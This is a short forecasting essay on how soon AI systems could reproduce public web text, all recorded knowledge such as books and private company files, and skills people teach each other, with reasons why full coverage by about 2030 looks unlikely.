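Public text could be the first kind of knowledge that AI systems reproduce almost completely. A system that can look things up can probably state most of what public web pages plainly say, if it finds the right page. Better searching and fewer mistakes could bring it close to full coverage by about 2030, though sites that block AI companies will cause some of the remaining gaps. A model working from its weights alone is very unlikely to come that close by then, because too many facts appear on only one or two pages. A claim that AI will know everything on the internet by 2028 is therefore unclear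 unless it specifies whether the AI can look things up.

Reproducing all recorded knowledge will take longer, mainly because much of it is hard to access. Scanning the remaining books would take decades at Google's past pace, though a large, well-funded effort might do it in ten years. Most company files and private letters are already digital or could be, but their owners have good reasons not to share them. Separate systems inside companies may cover much of this material within a few years, without any one system covering all of it. Full coverage by 2030 looks very unlikely, and faster progress in AI would do little to change that unless it also made owners more willing to share.

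A few years isn't a realistic estimate for reproducing everything people teach one another. Robots would need better hands and far more demonstrations. Somebody would have to reach thousands of communities, many of which might refuse, and some of the people who know the most are old and may die before anyone records what they know. People would also keep teaching one another new things during the recording. A laboratory that works out a better frame for its laser this week will show it to next week's visitors, and a system would learn about it only if it were there too or one of the visitors told it.
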